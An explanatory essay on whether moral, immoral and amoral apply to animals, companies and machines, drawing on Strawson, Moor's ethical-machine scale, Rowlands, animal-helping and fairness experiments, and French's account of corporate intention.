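# Moral, immoral or amoral: do ethical categories apply to animals, organisations and machines?

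## What do "moral", "immoral" and "amoral" mean, and what is a moral agent?

Ethics is the study of right and wrong conduct and of good and bad character. A moral agent is a being that can act for moral reasons and that others can hold responsible for what it does. Adult human beings are the standard example, and most of ethics deals with them. Storms and stones are not moral agents. Philosophers disagree about many other cases, including animals, young children, companies, states and, more recently, computer programs and robots that act without step-by-step human direction.

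Some of that disagreement is about facts, such as what goes on in a dog's mind or whether a machine has a mind at all, and some comes from the vocabulary. "Moral" can mean good, as the opposite of "immoral", or it can mean related to morality, as in "a moral question". Somebody who says dogs are not moral could mean that they behave badly, but far more likely means that moral criticism doesn't apply to them. "Amoral" and "moral agent" each have at least three meanings.

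### One injury, six causes

Suppose a woman breaks her wrist on the steps of a railway station. The same fracture could have any of six causes. A storm brings a branch down on her. A loose dog chasing a ball runs into her legs. An infant throws a toy out of a pram and she treads on it. A man late for his train shoves past her, seeing that she will probably fall and not caring. The company that runs the station has known for months about a loose step and has put off the repair to save money. Or a program that steers luggage robots sends one across the foot of the steps at rush hour because that route is the quickest.

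"Wrong" clearly applies to what the man did. It does not apply to the storm, which was bad for the woman but broke no rule that bound it. The dog and the infant are harder cases because they act. Delon (2024) points out in *Letting Animals Off the Hook* that not all agents are moral agents: dogs playing in a park follow tacit rules of a sort, but not moral ones, and when a dog or a child causes trouble, the adult in charge can be blamed. The woman may well shout at the dog, but she would not usually say that it had wronged her.

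People disagree about the company and the program. Many readily say that a company did wrong, but some mean the company itself and others mean its managers. People also readily say "the program made a mistake", but "the program wronged her" sounds odd to many, and it isn't immediately clear whether this reflects a real difference or only the unfamiliarity of the case.

### Three meanings of "amoral"

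People call the storm, the infant and the man "amoral" in three different senses. The storm is outside morality, so moral praise and blame do not apply to it. The infant can act, for example by reaching and throwing, but is incapable of grasping moral considerations. The usual view puts the dog in this category too, though some people disagree. The man is indifferent, because he can see that her safety matters but gives it no weight.

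Someone who is indifferent to morality can still be immoral, and the man is immoral because he is indifferent. Anything that lacks the capacity for morality, or falls outside it, cannot be immoral. To call someone immoral is to accuse them of violating a moral demand they could have met, so the term applies only to a moral agent, someone to whom others can sensibly address that demand.

The best-known version of this idea is in the philosopher P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay on resentment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Moral Responsibility*, Strawson observed that people resent an injury done out of contempt far more than the same injury done by accident, because they react to the other person's good or ill will. This leaves two separate ways of escaping blame, which Gary Watson later called excuses and exemptions. If the man had slipped on ice and knocked the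 woman over, he would have an excuse, because he showed her no disregard, but she could still demand regard from him in future. The infant has an exemption, because nobody can reasonably demand better of it. Strawson thought that people take an "objective" attitude towards exempt agents, treating them as something to manage, cure or train.

So calling a program amoral can mean that it is like the weather, a baby, or a man who pushes people on stairs. The first comparison implies that blaming the program is pointless, the second allows that it could still develop, and the third comes close to calling it wicked.

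In *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?*, DeBaets (2014) reserves the word "moral" for agents, decisions and actions whose aim at the good is "non-accidental". A robot that happens to do good while trying to do something else does not qualify. Anything with this orientation may be moral or, if it falls short of the good, immoral. It cannot be amoral, because being amoral means having no orientation toward the good at all. DeBaets leaves open what the good is and intends the definition for both humans and future robots, but only for discrete entities with an identifiable place where decisions arise, which leaves out institutions.

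The definition clearly separates storms from people, but it has more trouble with the man on the steps. Read strictly, it makes him amoral, because he has no orientation toward the good in this matter. He would therefore not be immoral, and the woman's anger would have no basis. The natural fix is to count his indifference as a moral failure because he could have cared. But the distinction then depends on the capacity to be oriented toward the good, which an agent can have while ignoring the good completely.

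### Agents, patients and outcomes

A moral patient is a being that others can wrong, whether or not it can do wrong itself. Haksar (1998), in *Agents versus recipients*, calls beings "recipients" if moral agents owe them consideration for their own sakes. Haksar describes followers of Immanuel Kant as holding that persons are the only agents and the only recipients, and that cruelty to animals is wrong because it may indirectly harm persons. Utilitarians, by contrast, extend consideration to every being with feelings, so animals are recipients without being agents. On most views, the woman, the man and the infant are all patients, but the infant is not an agent. Kicking a dog may therefore be wrong even if the dog is amoral.

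Haksar thinks that a moral agent, which can do wrong, must also be a moral patient, which can be wronged, unless one uses "moral agency" in a weak sense that includes robots and corporations without feelings.

Judging what happened is also different from judging whoever produced it. A broken wrist is bad under all six causes. A route that sends a heavy robot through a crowd is a bad route whether a dispatcher or a program chose it, and a sentence can be cruel to read even if a random process produced it. We can say all this without blaming anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates causal from moral responsibility with the example of a person who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. They caused the explosion but may not be blameworthy. A person can also act badly without causing injury. If the man shoves the woman and she keeps her balance,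 she is unhurt, but he has still treated her badly.

### What "moral agent" can mean

*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) compares two reference-work definitions of "moral agent" to show that the term is unclear. Haksar defines moral agents as "those expected to meet the demands of morality"; they are accountable, have duties, and are open to praise and blame. Watson defines them as those who can "act effectively and competently in moral matters", and adds that they are self-governing and answerable to others. Semler objects that an agent may have some of these features without the others, and that neither author makes clear which of them moral agency consists in.

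Moral competence and openness to blame can occur separately. A muddled, tactless adult may be poor at moral matters and still be open to blame. A program might give a hospital committee consistently sound advice on who should receive a scarce organ, which is a kind of moral competence, without anyone supposing that it deserved thanks or punishment. Being bound by duties looks harder to separate from being open to blame. *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* presents it as a fairly uncontroversial conceptual point that anything subject to moral standards is accountable under them, and Haksar likewise infers openness to praise and blame from having duties.

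Yet Haksar also gives an awkward case in *Collectives and moral agency* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1998). People tell a two-year-old that it ought not to kill, and they may punish the child if the punishment does some good. But they do not think the child deserves to suffer for what it did, as they might think Stalin deserved to. This "ought" is moral language even if its only purpose is training, and people use it before the child is a fit target of blame. Haksar agrees that children acquire moral sentiments partly by taking part in such talk.

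Haksar's solution is to accept two standards of moral agency. In a weak sense, which owes something to David Hume, an agent is open to moral praise and blame if its good or harmful conduct comes from its settled character. In the Kantian sense, a moral agent must also have a lasting self, free will and an inner life. This explains why people who argue about robots often misunderstand each other. One person denies that robots are moral agents because they have no inner life. A second agrees that they have none but thinks this is irrelevant. A third thinks an inner life is essential and expects that some future robot will have one. The first and second disagree about the standard, while the first and third may disagree only about what engineers can build.

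Semler's working definition counts something as a moral agent if it is able to act for moral reasons and to bear moral responsibility for what it does. This is one of the more demanding ordinary uses of the term. An entity must be a moral agent in this sense to be immoral. Competence alone is not enough, because a failure of competence is the same kind of fault as a miscalculation.

### Expressing oneself, answering and being blamed

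In 1996, Watson distinguished two "faces" of responsibility. An action is attributable to a person when it comes from their values and so shows what they stand for. A person is accountable when, as the philosopher Neil Levy summarises Watson, others can fairly impose sanctions for the action. Accountability has stricter conditions, because imposing sanctions raises questions of fairness that describing someone's conduct does not. Watson allowed that a brutal upbringing might make it unfair to blame a man fully for cruelty that was still attributable to him.

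In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, David Shoemaker (2011) argued for a third conception alongside these. He developed all three in his 2015 book, *Responsibility from the Margins*. Talbert (2016), in a review with the same title, explains them by what each one assesses.

| Kind of responsibility | What others assess | Typical responses | What the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
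| Attributability | Character | Admiration, disdain | Cares and commitments of its own |
| Answerability | Judgment | Approval, disapproval | The ability to weigh reasons for acting otherwise |
| Accountability | Regard for others | Gratitude, anger | The ability to take up another's point of view or feelings |

The man on the steps qualifies on every row. His shove shows what he cares about, the woman can ask why he pushed instead of waiting, and she can angrily demand that he acknowledge what he did to her. Shoemaker is interested in people who qualify on only some rows. On this account, it is fitting to disdain psychopaths for their cruelty. But they have such difficulty seeing other people's interests as reasons that it is unfitting to disapprove of their judgment or to feel the kind of anger that seeks acknowledgment. For some adults with mild intellectual disabilities, it may be unfitting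 to criticise their moral judgment but quite fitting to demand that they feel what they have done. Animals and very young children may lack a character in the relevant sense, in which case they would not qualify even on the first row.

Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker's paper of the same name, holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On this view, to be responsible for something is to be open in principle to a demand to justify it. Nobody is responsible for their height, for example, because "Why are you so short?" can be a request for an explanation but not for a justification. Smith treats accountability as answerability in cases where the agent has violated an obligation to someone, and does not count attributability alone as responsibility.

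The dispute concerns cases such as Shoemaker's example of a serial killer's mother, who still loves her son though she judges him worthless. Shoemaker says that her love reflects on her even though she has no reasons to offer for it. Smith suspects that she does have reasons, and that they lie in her history with her son, since a mother who had given him up at birth would presumably not feel the same. Smith concedes that there is no obvious way to settle who is right.

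Talbert raises a different doubt. Shoemaker ties blaming anger to the hope of getting through to the wrongdoer, but people are also angry at the dead and at committed torturers who will not respond to reproach. If such anger is a form of blame, an agent is not exempt from blame just because reproach cannot get through, and psychopaths may be open to more blame than Shoemaker allows.

The question "Is it responsible?" may therefore have more than one answer for an animal, company or machine. Someone who accepts Shoemaker's division could morally judge a thing to be cruel while denying that it would make sense to punish it. On Smith's view, we must first ask whether it makes sense to demand a justification from the thing. Engineers can usually explain, at least in outline, why a program chose a route, but that doesn't show that it makes sense to demand that the program justify its choice.

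### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

Machine ethics is the field that studies and builds machines whose decisions take account of ethical considerations. In this field, "artificial moral agent" can mean either a machine that makes moral decisions or one that is a moral agent in the full sense. A scale by the philosopher James Moor helps to distinguish the two. The lowest grade in Moor's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) is the ethical impact agent, which is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. A digital watch counts if it helps its owner get to appointments on time. Moor also describes a program that stores years as two digits. It compares dates correctly until 2000, when it starts to get them wrong and changes from an ethical impact agent into an unethical one.

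An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, usually about safety, built into its design. Examples include aircraft systems that warn pilots about the ground or an approaching plane, and cash machines that check the account before paying out. Moor describes this as built-in virtue, and gives a home computer that a virus has made send spam as an example of built-in vice.

An explicit ethical agent can identify ethically relevant information in many situations, work out what to do, and find a reasonable resolution when principles conflict. Moor describes such a machine as acting from ethics, not merely according to it. He takes examples from fiction, such as Robby, the robot in the 1956 film *Forbidden Planet*, which cannot kill a human even when ordered to. He also imagines a system that distributes aid after a hurricane and has to decide whom to help first. A full ethical agent,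 such as a normal adult human, makes ethical judgments too, but also has the features that people usually ascribe to one another, including consciousness, intentionality (the capacity of mental states to be about something) and free will.

The boundaries between these kinds of agent are not always sharp. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that an implicit and an explicit agent may sometimes differ only in degree, and that an explicit agent has general principles or at least acts as if it had them. Most of the philosophical dispute is about the difference between having principles and acting as if one had them. Moor also regarded explicit ethical robots as futuristic, but he wrote before language models could discuss a moral dilemma at length.

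"Ethical" means different things at different levels of the scale. We use it to judge the watch by its outcomes and the cash machine by its design. The spam-sending computer is not immoral, even if its software contains vices. Even an explicit ethical agent need not be morally responsible for anything. Moor proposes to hold such robots causally responsible, and to repair or reprogram them when they go wrong, which is very close to Strawson's objective attitude. Only the full ethical agent is clearly a moral agent in the sense that "immoral" requires.

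### The capacities that philosophers propose

Proposals differ on what a machine or a dog would need to be a moral agent. DeBaets asks for a body, learning, empathy and an aim at the good, while Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders ask only for interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, none of which needs a mind. Six capacities come up most often. Semler, who argues that moral agency does not require consciousness, gives useful definitions of the first four.

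On the standard theory, an event is an intentional action if mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions cause it in the right way. The man's shove is therefore an intentional action, unlike a sneeze. On looser theories, any behaviour directed at a goal counts as action, so bacteria and simple learning programs are agents too.

Someone has moral concepts if they can use ideas such as wrongness or equality accurately and appropriately. This plausibly requires at least being able to tell a moral rule, such as one against hitting, from a convention, such as which fork to use. Toddlers act, but Semler thinks they are not yet moral agents because they lack these concepts.

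Reasons-responsiveness is the capacity to recognise reasons as reasons and to change one's conduct when they change. Semler divides the moral version into three abilities, using the example of Aleks, whose quickest way home would injure a bystander. Aleks must notice that the injury is morally relevant, treat it as a reason against taking that route, and have enough control over his decision that it would be different if the reasons were different. A person can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, someone may know that pain counts against an action but be unable to recognise pain in a face.

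Moral understanding involves both responding to reasons and grasping why they count. Someone could apply a moral rulebook without error and understand none of it. Semler distinguishes the two using abilities listed by the philosopher Alison Hills: following another person's explanation of why something is wrong, explaining it in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case.

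"Feeling" can refer to phenomenal consciousness or sentience, which are easily confused. Phenomenal consciousness means that there is something it is like to be in a state, and it includes neutral experiences such as seeing a square. Sentience is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, especially pain and pleasure. People who say that moral agency requires feeling often mean sentience, and in particular affective empathy, which is sharing what another person feels rather than only knowing what they feel.

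Freedom has been disputed the longest. On one common account, an agent acts freely if it could have done otherwise. Others, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, have thought it enough that a person acts as they choose, without physical restraint or threats, even if earlier causes fixed the choice. Kantians require more. In the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The inner life and the Kantian view* (1998), Haksar describes their moral agent as a lasting self that can, after reflection, change its own character or leave it alone, and whose choice no earlier cause settles. On such a view, a person deserves no moral credit for having a good nature. Ludwig Wittgenstein similarly granted that the philosopher G. E. Moore's innocence might be lovable, but thought it was no credit to him because he had never had to fight for it.

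## Can animals act morally or immorally?

In December 1457, officials in the Burgundian village of Savigny arrested a sow and her six piglets for murdering a five-year-old boy, Jehan Martin. *Pigs Might Try*, an essay on the case, recounts that the pigs were jailed with their owner, Jehan Bailly, and came before the local judge a month later. Two lawyers prosecuted, and a third may have acted for the pigs. After hearing at least nine witnesses, the judge decided that Bailly should have watched his animals more closely but that the pigs were responsible for the death. The sow was hanged by her hind legs from a tree. The piglets had blood on them, but the court let them go home because of their youth and "the corrupting influence of their mother" (as quoted in *Medieval animal trials*, 2013).

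The court excused the piglets for being young, as people excuse children. That excuse makes sense only if a grown pig should have known better, so the court treated the sow as a moral agent, at least formally.

Courts in France, Switzerland, Italy and Germany tried animals from the thirteenth century onwards, so Savigny was not an isolated case. The usual defendant was a pig and the usual victim a small child. Popular Science's *In medieval France, murderous pigs faced trial and execution* quotes the historian Sven Gins, who points out that medieval pigs were much closer to wild boar than modern pigs are. Surviving receipts show payments for hangmen, rope and new gloves for the hangman. In 1349 a Norman prison held a pig for 146 days at two deniers a day, the same rate it charged for people. Clerks tended to write "murder", which meant a planned or hidden killing, rather than "homicide",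 which could be excusable. Church courts dealt separately with mice and insects that damaged crops.

E. P. Evans, whose 1906 book introduced the animal trials to English readers, attributed them to a "childish disposition" to punish irrational creatures. Later historians have looked more closely at the law and folklore of the time. On one account, a trial gave villagers some sense of order by turning a horrifying accident into a misdeed with a culprit and a remedy. Gins calls the trials "instances of human exceptionalism", and an animal that ate a child had upset the belief that God made animals to serve people. None of these explanations requires that anyone thought a pig could understand a prohibition on killing. In 1317, the owner of a horse that had killed a man near Paris hid it from the judges, who fined him and hanged an effigy of the horse.

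Most people today would say that the sow, like an infant, is amoral in the sense that she is incapable of acting morally or immorally. Whether that is true of all animals depends partly on what they think and feel and partly on how much understanding morality requires.

### Stepping back from a motive

Immanuel Kant set a high requirement for acting morally or immorally, and the philosopher Christine Korsgaard is its best-known modern defender. As Korsgaard explains in *A Kantian Case for Animal Rights*, rationality in Kant's sense is the ability to reflect on the reasons for one's beliefs and actions and to decide whether they are good reasons. This is different from intelligence.

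A hungry dog that sees a sausage on a plate may be clever enough to wait until everyone leaves the room before taking it. A hungry person can notice that they want the sausage and ask whether wanting it is a good enough reason to take it, which the dog never does. In her 1992 Tanner Lectures, Korsgaard starts from this question to explain what justifies the demands morality makes on us. Once someone can step back from a desire, the desire alone no longer settles what they will do. They need some principle for acting on it or refusing to, and moral principles are of this kind. An animal that cannot step back from its desires cannot answer the question rightly or wrongly. On this view, the sow of Savigny did nothing immoral, and a dog that keeps a lost child warm does nothing moral either.

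Korsgaard does not think that animals are mere mechanisms. According to Kohler (2021), in *On Christine Korsgaard, Kantianism, and animals*, she applies the same standard to animal and human agency, which is that an agent maintains itself as the kind of being it is. In *Fellow Creatures*, Korsgaard (2005) argues that people owe duties to animals even though animals owe none to people. This makes animals moral patients, so the reflection requirement does not license cruelty to them.

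An obvious difficulty for the Kantian view is that people often act well without reflecting. A woman who pulls a stranger's child out of the path of a bus has no time to examine her motives. A Kantian can reply that the capacity to reflect is what matters, whether or not she uses it. She could have asked herself whether to act, and she can say afterwards why it was right. That reply seems fair, but it means accepting that a moral act need not involve any reflection, which leaves open why the unused capacity makes such a difference.

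### Social instincts and species with their own rules

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argued that morality grows out of social instincts. He thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed about as far as ours. He used the example of a migrating swallow to explain remorse. Late in the season, the urge to fly south can overpower a mother's attachment to her chicks, and she leaves them to die in the nest. Darwin suggested that if she could remember them on arrival, she would be in agony, because the urge to migrate would have passed while the attachment remained.

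But the swallow doesn't remember what it did, and Darwin defined a moral being as one that can compare its past and future actions or motives and approve or disapprove of them. He saw no reason to think other animals could do this, so he drew the line quite close to where Korsgaard draws it. But he saw a gradual path up to that line, and his account leaves open that some other species is partway along it.

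The primatologist Frans de Waal opposed what he called "veneer theory", the idea that morality is a thin layer over a selfish animal nature. He and Stephanie Preston developed an account of empathy known as the Russian doll model, because each ability contains a simpler one. In *Animal empathy reconsidered*, Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026) describe the innermost doll as emotional contagion, in which one animal catches another's fear or distress. Concern and consolation build on that, followed by taking the other's perspective and giving help suited to its situation. De Waal found moral sentiments and social pressure in other primates to some degree, but he saw little sign of impartial judgment and reasoning outside our species. He was reluctant to call a chimpanzee a moral being. Silk and House (2011) give a reason for similar caution in *Evolutionary Foundations of Human Prosocial Sentiments*,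 where they report that other primates behave altruistically, but in a much narrower range of ways than humans.

Marc Bekoff, who studies animal behaviour, and the philosopher Jessica Pierce went further in *Wild Justice* (2009). They defined morality as a set of behaviours that show regard for others and regulate life in a group, and grouped them under cooperation, empathy and justice. Their best evidence comes from play among dogs, wolves and coyotes. A dog bows before a play fight to signal that its bites will be playful, and a strong animal may hold back or roll over so that a weaker one keeps playing. Animals that bow and then attack in earnest find it harder to get play partners. Bekoff and Pierce concluded that some species have moralities of their own, and that their members are moral agents within their own communities. In their view, a wolf can wrong another wolf but not the elk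 it kills, because wolf norms do not cover elk.

If morality simply means behaviour of this sort, then wolves clearly have some. Korsgaard could accept every observation as a description of how wolves treat one another and still say that whether a wolf *ought* to play fair is a separate question. The definition does not resolve her objection, because it leaves out what she thinks makes a rule moral.

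### Rowlands's moral subject

The philosopher Mark Rowlands tries to answer the Kantians on their own terms by arguing that animals can act for moral reasons. *¿Pueden los animales ser morales?* (Rowlands, 2012) adds a third category, the moral subject, to those of moral agent and moral patient. A moral subject is at least sometimes motivated to act by moral considerations. Rowlands holds that animals can be moral subjects, though they are not responsible for what they do.

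One of Rowlands's cases is an elephant called Grace. In Kenya in 2003, an old matriarch named Eleanor collapsed, and Grace, who came from a different family, lifted her to her feet and tried to get her to walk. Eleanor fell again. Grace pushed at her, called loudly, and was still beside her as night fell. Rowlands observes that nobody would hesitate to credit Grace with compassion if she were human.

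Rowlands argues that compassion is about something. Grace's distress concerns Eleanor's condition, whereas a gloomy mood need not concern anything in particular. Some emotions that are about something are also morally laden, which for Rowlands means that they are misguided unless a particular moral claim is true. Indignation, for example, is misguided if nobody has done anything wrong. Compassion, on this account, likewise depends on the claim that the other's suffering is bad.

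Grace surely can't think "Eleanor's suffering is bad" in those words, but Rowlands replies that she doesn't need to. A dog barking up a tree has no zoological concept of a squirrel, but we can still use the sentence "there is a squirrel in the tree" to say when the dog has got things right. In the same way, an animal's emotion can be correct or misguided by the standard of a moral claim that the animal never entertains. If compassion then moves Grace to help, she is moved by a consideration with moral content, which is all the definition requires. Rowlands adds that the animal's sensitivity to what is good or bad in a situation must come from a reliable mechanism, to exclude cases where the animal is right only by luck. The animal may have no access to how the mechanism works.

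A Kantian will object that a motive has no moral authority over an animal that cannot examine it. Grace's compassion may push her towards Eleanor just as hunger pushes her towards leaves. If she cannot ask whether to follow it or hold back, she does not control it, and it is only something that happens to her. Calling it a moral reason implies that she ought to follow it, but "ought" does not seem to apply without that control.

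Rowlands responds by questioning how examining a motive could supply the control. If I feel an urge to hit someone, I may reflect and judge that I should not. But that judgment is also a mental state, produced partly by my upbringing and temperament. If I was at the mercy of the urge, it is unclear why I am not equally at the mercy of the judgment, and examining the judgment only moves the problem up another level. Rowlands calls the belief that a higher level solves it "the miracle of the meta". He concludes that a moral motive must get its authority from being a reliable and correct response to the situation. Grace's motives could have this authority. So could those of Prince Myshkin, the hero of Dostoevsky's *The Idiot*, whom Rowlands imagines as a man of consistently kind impulses who never inspects them. Most readers would hesitate to say that such a man never acts morally.

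The regress shows that reflection is not *sufficient* for control, but reflection could still be necessary, as oxygen is for fire. Rowlands therefore also has to argue that no other notion of control would separate people from elephants. This is harder to establish, because it means ruling out accounts that nobody has yet proposed.

Rowlands had a simpler exchange with the philosopher Tom Sorell, who holds that only human beings act morally. Rowlands accuses him of "moral intellectualism". In *Sorell vs Rowlands*, Sorell summarises this as the view that acting morally requires the ability to think about or describe one's conduct in moral terms. In *Can animals be moral*, an essay for the Institute of Art and Ideas, Rowlands replies that this ability is neither sufficient nor necessary. A man may sincerely describe his motives as noble while acting from quite different ones.

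Rowlands thinks animals don't understand themselves or what they are doing, so nobody should blame them. *Can Animals Be Moral?*, a review of his book of the same name, praises his theory for avoiding the claim that animals are responsible for their choices. Delon doubts that the theory can avoid this so easily. If Grace acts out of real concern for Eleanor, she shows the good will that matters on Strawson's account, and seems to deserve some credit. So either animals are more responsible than Rowlands allows, or their motives are less moral than he claims.

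The dilemma is more uncomfortable when the conduct is bad. In the 1970s, Jane Goodall's team at Gombe in Tanzania found that a chimpanzee called Passion and her daughter Pom were seizing and eating other females' infants. Rowlands's theory allows for bad motives as well as good ones, so if anything like malice moved Passion, she acted for a morally bad reason. Rowlands would still not call her immoral in the sense of blameworthy. Delon asks what then excuses her. Her lack of understanding can excuse her only if a motive can be malicious without that understanding.

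### Monkeys that went hungry

All this shows, at most, that it is *conceptually* possible for animals to act for moral reasons. Whether any do is an empirical question, and the case that some do relies heavily on a few experiments. In 1964, the psychiatrist Jules Masserman and colleagues trained rhesus monkeys to get food by pulling either of two chains. They then wired the chain that gave more food so that it also shocked a second monkey in plain view. About two thirds of the 15 monkeys switched to the other chain, though it gave half as much food. Of the rest, one stopped pulling either chain for five days and another for twelve. Monkeys were more likely to avoid shocking the other animal if they knew it or had been shocked themselves.

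These monkeys gave up food, some of them for days, but the experiment cannot show whom they were trying to spare. They may simply have found the sight of a convulsing monkey unpleasant or frightening, and avoided the chain as they would avoid a loud noise. Research on rats had already raised this problem. In 1962, George Rice and Priscilla Gainer found that rats would press a bar to lower another rat that was squealing in a harness. The following year, J. J. Lavery and P. J. Foley reported that rats pressed a bar to switch off recorded squeals, but pressed even more to switch off white noise.

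The monkeys that had themselves been shocked may have known what the other monkey was going through, or they may have learned to fear anything connected with shocks. De Waal could accept either as a precursor of empathy, because emotional contagion is central to his model. Contagion alone is not enough for Rowlands, because a monkey that only wants its own distress to stop is not acting out of compassion.

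### Rats that opened the door

Later experimenters tried to separate helping from escaping an unpleasant sight. Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Helping a cagemate in need*, put one rat in an arena with its cagemate shut inside a narrow tube. The free rat had not been trained to open the tube but could do so by tipping over the door, which took some force. Sessions ran daily for 12 days. If the free rat had not opened the door by a set time, the experimenter opened it halfway.

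By the end of the experiment, 23 of the 30 free rats with a trapped companion were regularly opening the door to release it, usually within minutes. They took about a week to learn how, on average. Only five of the 40 rats in control groups, whose tubes were empty or held a toy rat, became regular openers. One of these groups also had a free cagemate on the other side of a screen, to check that company alone did not prompt rats to open the door. All six females in the trapped-companion group learned to free the other rat, compared with 17 of the 24 males.

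Two further tests examined the rats' motives. In one, the door released the trapped rat into a separate compartment, so opening it gave the free rat no contact with its cagemate. Nine rats that had already learned the task kept opening the door for a cagemate but stopped when the tube was empty. In the other test, a second tube held five chocolate chips. The rats opened both tubes about equally quickly, although some retellings say they freed their companion before touching the chocolate. In roughly half of the trials, the freed rat got some of the chocolate. Free rats ate 3.5 chips on average, while rats with no companion ate nearly all five.

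Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues thought it likely that the rats were acting to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat", so even their own reading left the old ambiguity unresolved. Critics soon added another. The rats in the separate-compartment test had already learned to open the door when doing so brought them company, so Alan Silberberg and colleagues ran the test on rats with no such history. *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* reports that these rats took significantly longer to open the door when opening it did not lead to contact. Experienced rats also kept touching the door after the experimenters had disconnected it, and freed rats often went back into the tube, which would be surprising if they found it very distressing. Silberberg's team thought that the free rats wanted company and that the trapped ones at first disliked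 the tube mainly because it was new.

The desire for company doesn't fully explain why rodents free each other. *In search of prosociality in rodents*, a review of the field, found five studies that prevented contact after the release, and in all five the rodents could still learn to open the door. In a more recent experiment that also prevented contact, *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior*, five of eight rats regularly freed a cagemate and four of eight freed a stranger of another strain. With groups of eight, the difference between cagemates and strangers means little, but a desire for company doesn't easily explain why half of the rats freed a stranger they could not join.

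Habit is another possible explanation for why rats free their companions. *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* found that rats with practice at freeing a companion kept opening the box when it was empty. This conflicts with the 2011 result, in which rats eventually stopped, and suggests that some rats may come to find opening the door rewarding in itself.

It is now well established that rats release one another. *Failure to Find Altruistic Food Sharing in Rats* describes the effect as reliable across laboratories but the mechanism as still in dispute. Newen and colleagues think further rat studies will not settle whether rats are "fully" empathetic or not at all, and suggest describing a partial form of empathy for each species instead. A partial form might well satisfy de Waal. The detail matters more for Rowlands, because catching another's distress and being concerned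 about it are different motives, even if either could lead a rat to open the door. Ants also dig and tug to free trapped nestmates, and few people would attribute that to compassion.

### Capuchins and unequal pay

The experiments with monkeys and rats concern something like kindness, but in 2003 Sarah Brosnan and de Waal looked for something like fairness. They taught brown capuchin monkeys to hand back a small granite token for food. Two monkeys sat side by side and traded in turn, 25 times each per session. When both received cucumber, they completed the trade about 95 per cent of the time. When the partner got a grape, which capuchins much prefer, the monkey still getting cucumber did so only 60 per cent of the time, according to CBS News, and when the partner got the grape for doing nothing, the rate fell to 20 per cent. Some monkeys threw the cucumber out of the test chamber. The results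 came from only five monkeys, all female, because males in preliminary tests had shown no such reaction.

The main rival explanation is disappointment. A monkey that can see a grape may lose interest in cucumber whoever gets the grape. Brosnan and de Waal had tested for this by putting grapes in the empty place where the partner usually sat, and refusals rose in that test too. In a 2004 reply to critics, they said that over a session refusals became less frequent when the grape was merely visible and more frequent when another monkey was eating it. They also said that they had been looking for evolutionary precursors of the human response to inequality, and had not meant to show that capuchins share it.

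Researchers went on to try similar tests on apes, parrots, crows and many other animals, with mixed results. Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, asked for the raw data from 30 studies in which animals could accept or refuse a reward, and obtained 23 sets. Together these covered 302 animals of 18 species and 60,430 observations. The analysis estimated how the odds of a refusal changed under different conditions. Converted from the logarithmic scale that the statistical models use, the results for all species are:

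| Comparison | Animals | Change in odds of refusal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner treated better, against all other conditions | 302 | +29% | −3% to +72% |
| Better food on show, against no better food on show | 302 | +67% | +11% to +160% |
| Partner treated better, against better food merely on show | 244 | 0% | −32% to +41% |

The bottom row matters most because it separates the effect of comparison with another animal from the effect of seeing better food. The best estimate there is no effect, though the interval is wide enough to allow a modest one in either direction. Capuchins analysed separately also showed no significant effect, but the data included only 43 of them. Ritov and colleagues had to leave out studies of dogs, which mostly measure how many times a dog will obey a command before it gives up. Those studies have often reported a reaction to unequal treatment.

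Later evidence from bonobos is mixed. *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues, 2025) combined new trials with older data and found that the odds of a bonobo trading its token were 3.25 times as high when its partner got the same food as when the partner got something better. In a second experiment, either a person or a machine handed out the rewards. The bonobos refused most often when a machine gave their partner better food, which counts against the explanation that they refuse because they are disappointed in a person for withholding a treat. But they showed no such reaction when a person gave their partner better food, although an aversion to inequality would predict one, and Radovanović and colleagues have no explanation for this. Only six bonobos took part in the new trials.

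Even a clear result would be weaker evidence of morality than the word "fairness" suggests. In the ultimatum game, the usual test of fairness in humans, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Refusing therefore removes the inequality. *Inequity aversion in dogs* points out that a capuchin that throws away its cucumber makes the inequality worse, because its partner keeps the grape. The capuchin is also objecting, at most, to its own share. People sometimes object to getting more than others, and Ritov and colleagues note that a sense of fairness that includes this objection is generally considered unique to humans.

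## Can a company or a state be a moral agent?

A capuchin may resent a bad trade, but it cannot say what was wrong with it. Companies and states can give reasons, and they do so when they publish codes of conduct, answer complaints and defend their decisions in court. Yet few people believe that a company feels anything, and it has no body or brain beyond those of the people who work for it. People still blame organisations, as when many accused the United States of fighting an immoral war in Vietnam, which is different from accusing particular generals.

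The charge that the railway company wronged the woman who broke her wrist may be shorthand for saying that certain managers did. In that case the company itself is amoral, like the storm and the infant. But if the charge is literally true, the company is immoral, and some moral agents are not living creatures.

### How a company could have intentions

The philosopher Peter French gave the best-known argument for the literal reading in his 1979 paper "The Corporation as a Moral Person". The argument relies on what he called a corporate internal decision structure, which consists of a chart of who reports to whom and who may decide what, and rules for recognising which decisions count as the company's own.

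French imagined three executives voting on whether Gulf Oil should join a uranium cartel. They have reports from many departments. The executives and the people who wrote the reports all have their own motives, and one executive may be hoping for promotion. But the company's rules turn the vote into Gulf Oil's decision, and the reasons that count under those rules concern the company's policies and interests, not anybody's promotion. French called this a "subordination and synthesis" of what individuals intend and do. It is then true both that three people voted for private reasons and that a company joined a cartel for corporate reasons. French concluded that companies are full moral persons.

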